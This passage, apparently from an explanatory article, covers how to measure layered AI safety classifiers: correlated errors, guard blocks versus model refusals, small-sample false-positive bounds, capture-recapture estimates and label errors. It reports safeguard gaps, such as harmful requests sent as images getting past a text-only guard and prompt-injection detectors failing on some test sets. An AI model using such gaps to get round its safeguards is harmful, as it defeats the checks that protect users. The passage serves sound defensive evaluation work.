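Part of that gap may come from comparing different prompts. The attack was partly random and was run separately against each safeguard. Two of the filters blocked almost nothing, yet the prediction from the separate runs was 65% attack success for that pair, compared with 72% when the researchers attacked the pair directly and 74% with no safeguard. Some tasks probably succeeded in one run and failed in another by luck, and that luck was counted as protection from the filters.

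A run with no safeguards helps to avoid mistaking safeguards that did nothing for ones that share a serious weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, two of them had an error correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so their errors also matched those of the unprotected model perfectly.

### Did the guard refuse, or the model?

The model behind a stack can refuse harmful requests by itself, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't prove that the classifiers did anything. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured guard blocks and model refusals separately. When a guard in their system blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request. They counted exact copies of that sentence as blocks and used a language model to count refusals among the remaining answers.

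They tested one guard, WildGuard, with two open models and 100 harmful requests at a time. Only the material that the guard read changed.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request itself in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

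The 99% could never occur in live use, because an attacker doesn't supply the plain version. It can easily occur in a test, because the benchmark's files contain both versions and the testing code may pass the wrong one to the guard. When Zhang and colleagues gave a different type of defence only what the attacker had sent, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3. A developer should therefore check that every classifier in a test receives exactly what it would receive in production.

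The model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway, so the guard's share of refusals still doesn't show how much harm the guard prevents. Measuring that takes a second run without the guard. In another experiment, the researchers sent the same plainly worded requests either as text or as a picture of the text, and measured attack success, the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

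| Model and format | No guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, text | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| Pixtral, image | 60% | 59% | 2% |
| InternVL3, text | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3, image | 8% | 7% | 0% |

WildGuard blocked all 100 requests as text and none as images, because it accepts only text. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 98 or 99 of them. In another test, WildGuard blocked no harmless image requests either, so a developer who measured only false alarms would have given it a perfect score.

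With InternVL3, the gap in WildGuard's coverage hardly matters, since that model refuses most of these requests on its own. If a developer tested the stack with InternVL3 and then switched to Pixtral, which refuses few of them, attack success on images would rise from 7% to 59% with no change to the guard. Replacing the main model is therefore a reason to retest the whole system.

### How many test items are enough?

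If a stack's true false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* harmless test items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so a test with no flags rules out rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 people in which nobody had a particular side effect, because such a trial can't prove that the drug never causes it.

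Showing that a stack's false positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless items without a single flag. Each flag raises the number.

| False alarms in the test | Harmless items needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 15,500 |

A stack that meets the target will often fail such a small test. If its true rate is 0.04%, it has only a 9% chance of getting through 6,000 items without a flag. The developer would need about 200,000 items to have a two-in-three chance of showing that this stack's rate is below 0.05%.

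Harmless items are easy to get. If 1 live request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 6,000 will contain fewer than one harmful request on average, so reviewers only need to read the few that the stack flags. The items do need to differ in substance, because 6,000 rewordings of 60 questions give little more information than the 60 questions.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 2% of the 6,000 harmless requests are about biology, there are only 120 of them, and finding no false positives among them still allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%. That figure, 3/*n*, is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make those effects seem more common than they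 are.

The rule also works for misses. If a stack catches all 300 harmful hacking requests in a test, that rules out a miss rate above 1% on similar requests. Each further risk needs its own 300 requests. But a developer who writes the test requests can't be sure that real attackers would write similar ones.

Measuring recall on live traffic is much harder. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains why for social media platforms. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flagged posts, but to estimate recall they must also search the unflagged posts for violations, which might make up 1 in 1,000 of them. Estimating that frequency with a relative standard error of 20% would mean reading about 25,000 posts. If a stack has 90% recall and 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged requests is harmful,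 and the same standard error would require reading about 2.5 million.

### Estimating the harm that no classifier flagged

A method that takes less work uses the overlap between two classifiers. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, called capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If half of the second group do, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

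*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this to a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a classifier based on meaning flagged 56, and both flagged the same 30. The keyword search therefore found 30 of the classifier's 56, or 54%. If it also found 54% of all the relevant markets, there must be about 91. In general:

estimated total = (number A found × number B found) / number both found

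The Chapman estimator, which makes a small correction for bias, gives an estimated total of 90.9 markets, with a 95% interval from 78 to 104. The two methods together flagged 75 different markets, so by this estimate they missed about 16. Disease researchers also use this kind of estimate to check their records. *Hepatitis A surveillance* calculates the combined recall of two reporting systems by dividing the number of cases that either one recorded by the estimated total. The same calculation gives 82% for the prediction markets.

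In a stack, reviewers first have to remove the false alarms from both classifiers' lists. Otherwise, false alarms that only one classifier raises would increase the estimate, because they add to that classifier's total without adding to the overlap.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the classifiers detect requests independently. In the example with three classifiers, A caught 178 hacking requests and B caught 160, including 156 that A also caught. The formula gives an estimated total of 182.6 hacking requests. A and B together caught 182, so by this estimate they missed about one, but they actually missed 18.

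The 18 had no effect on the estimate because neither classifier caught them. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns that when some items are much harder to find than the rest, both searchers appear to have found nearly everything and seem more accurate than they are. This applies to well-disguised requests, which are much harder to catch than other requests.

Correlation can also come from how the lists are made. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the doctors who code a diagnosis in French hospital records often also report the case to other databases. A case in one list is then more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can check how far the sources depend on each other. A third classifier would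 help a stack in the same way, though it would reveal little about a disguise that all three miss.

The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when two classifiers target the same risk, and it is useless when they target different risks. Hacking classifier A and biology classifier C rarely flag the same request, so the formula would give about 2,090 harmful requests in the example, when there are 400.

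### Errors in the answer key

All these figures depend on labels, which are often wrong. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a guard that checks a model's answers as the model writes them. They reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of the guard.

| Cause | Share of the errors |
|---|---|
| The guard was wrong | 66.6% |
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 19.4% |
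| The benchmark applied a different policy | 18.1% |

The shares add up to 104.1% because some errors had two causes. In the developers' view, about a third of the apparent errors were not clearly the guard's fault. They judged the cases against their own policy, so a neutral reviewer might attribute more of them to the guard. The audit covered only items on which the guard and the benchmark disagreed. If a wrong verdict matched a wrong label, it counted as correct and was left out of the audit. Correcting labels only where the two disagree will therefore make a guard look better than correcting every label would.

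Wrong labels matter most when the target false positive rate is very low. If 0.5% of the "harmless" items in a test are really harmful, a perfect classifier will flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten times a target of 0.05%. Wrong labels also distort the measured overlap between classifiers' errors, because all the classifiers that classify a mislabelled item correctly appear to make the same mistake.

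Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, which adds its own errors. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader the same answer twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, 167 of which a second grader judged to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as safe answers would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards under the strongest attack.

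### The mix of test items

A classifier's score also depends heavily on which test items the researchers choose. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found this when it compared detectors on several test sets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. One set paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and another paired prompt injections with harmless prompts that contained suspicious words.

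DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored highest on the set with ordinary instructions, at about 0.75. A much simpler detector that looks only at words and word pairs scored 0.50 on that set, but it came first on the set with suspicious words, with 0.81. A developer who tested on only one set would therefore have chosen a different detector depending on which set they used.

The scores of LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner for prompt injection, varied in the same way. It scored 0.72 on a standard injection benchmark, close to the best result, but 0.45 on the set with suspicious words. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it caught none of the attacks in that set. But the set has only 339 harmless prompts, so the threshold allowed only about three false alarms, and a few unusual prompts could have determined the result.

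F1 also rises with the share of harmful items, because precision does. In the six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues used, between 16.7% and 57.4% of answers were unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have an F1 score of 75% at the lowest share and 91% at the highest. On live traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, its F1 score would be about 0.2%. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore more useful to report than F1, and the developer can combine them with the real base rate.

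Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark also inflates the results, by about three points of F1 in Lenin and colleagues' measurements. They used one decision rule throughout, because requests to a guard in live use aren't labelled with the benchmark they resemble.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards from several companies on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It published the prompts it used to instruct the guards, which makes the work easier to check. It also reported recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, so readers can see which type of error each guard makes.

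However, its headline ranking is based on an equally weighted average of F1 scores from three datasets. These include ToxicChat, which has 5,083 real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic, and XSTest, which has 450 handwritten prompts, 44% of them unsafe. A guard's rank therefore depends partly on how it handles a few hundred deliberately tricky examples. XSTest also has only 250 safe prompts, so even a guard that flagged none of them could have a true false positive rate of 1.2%.

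The comparison covers only prompts, not answers. It also scores each guard separately, so it can help a developer shortlist guards but not choose ones that work well together.
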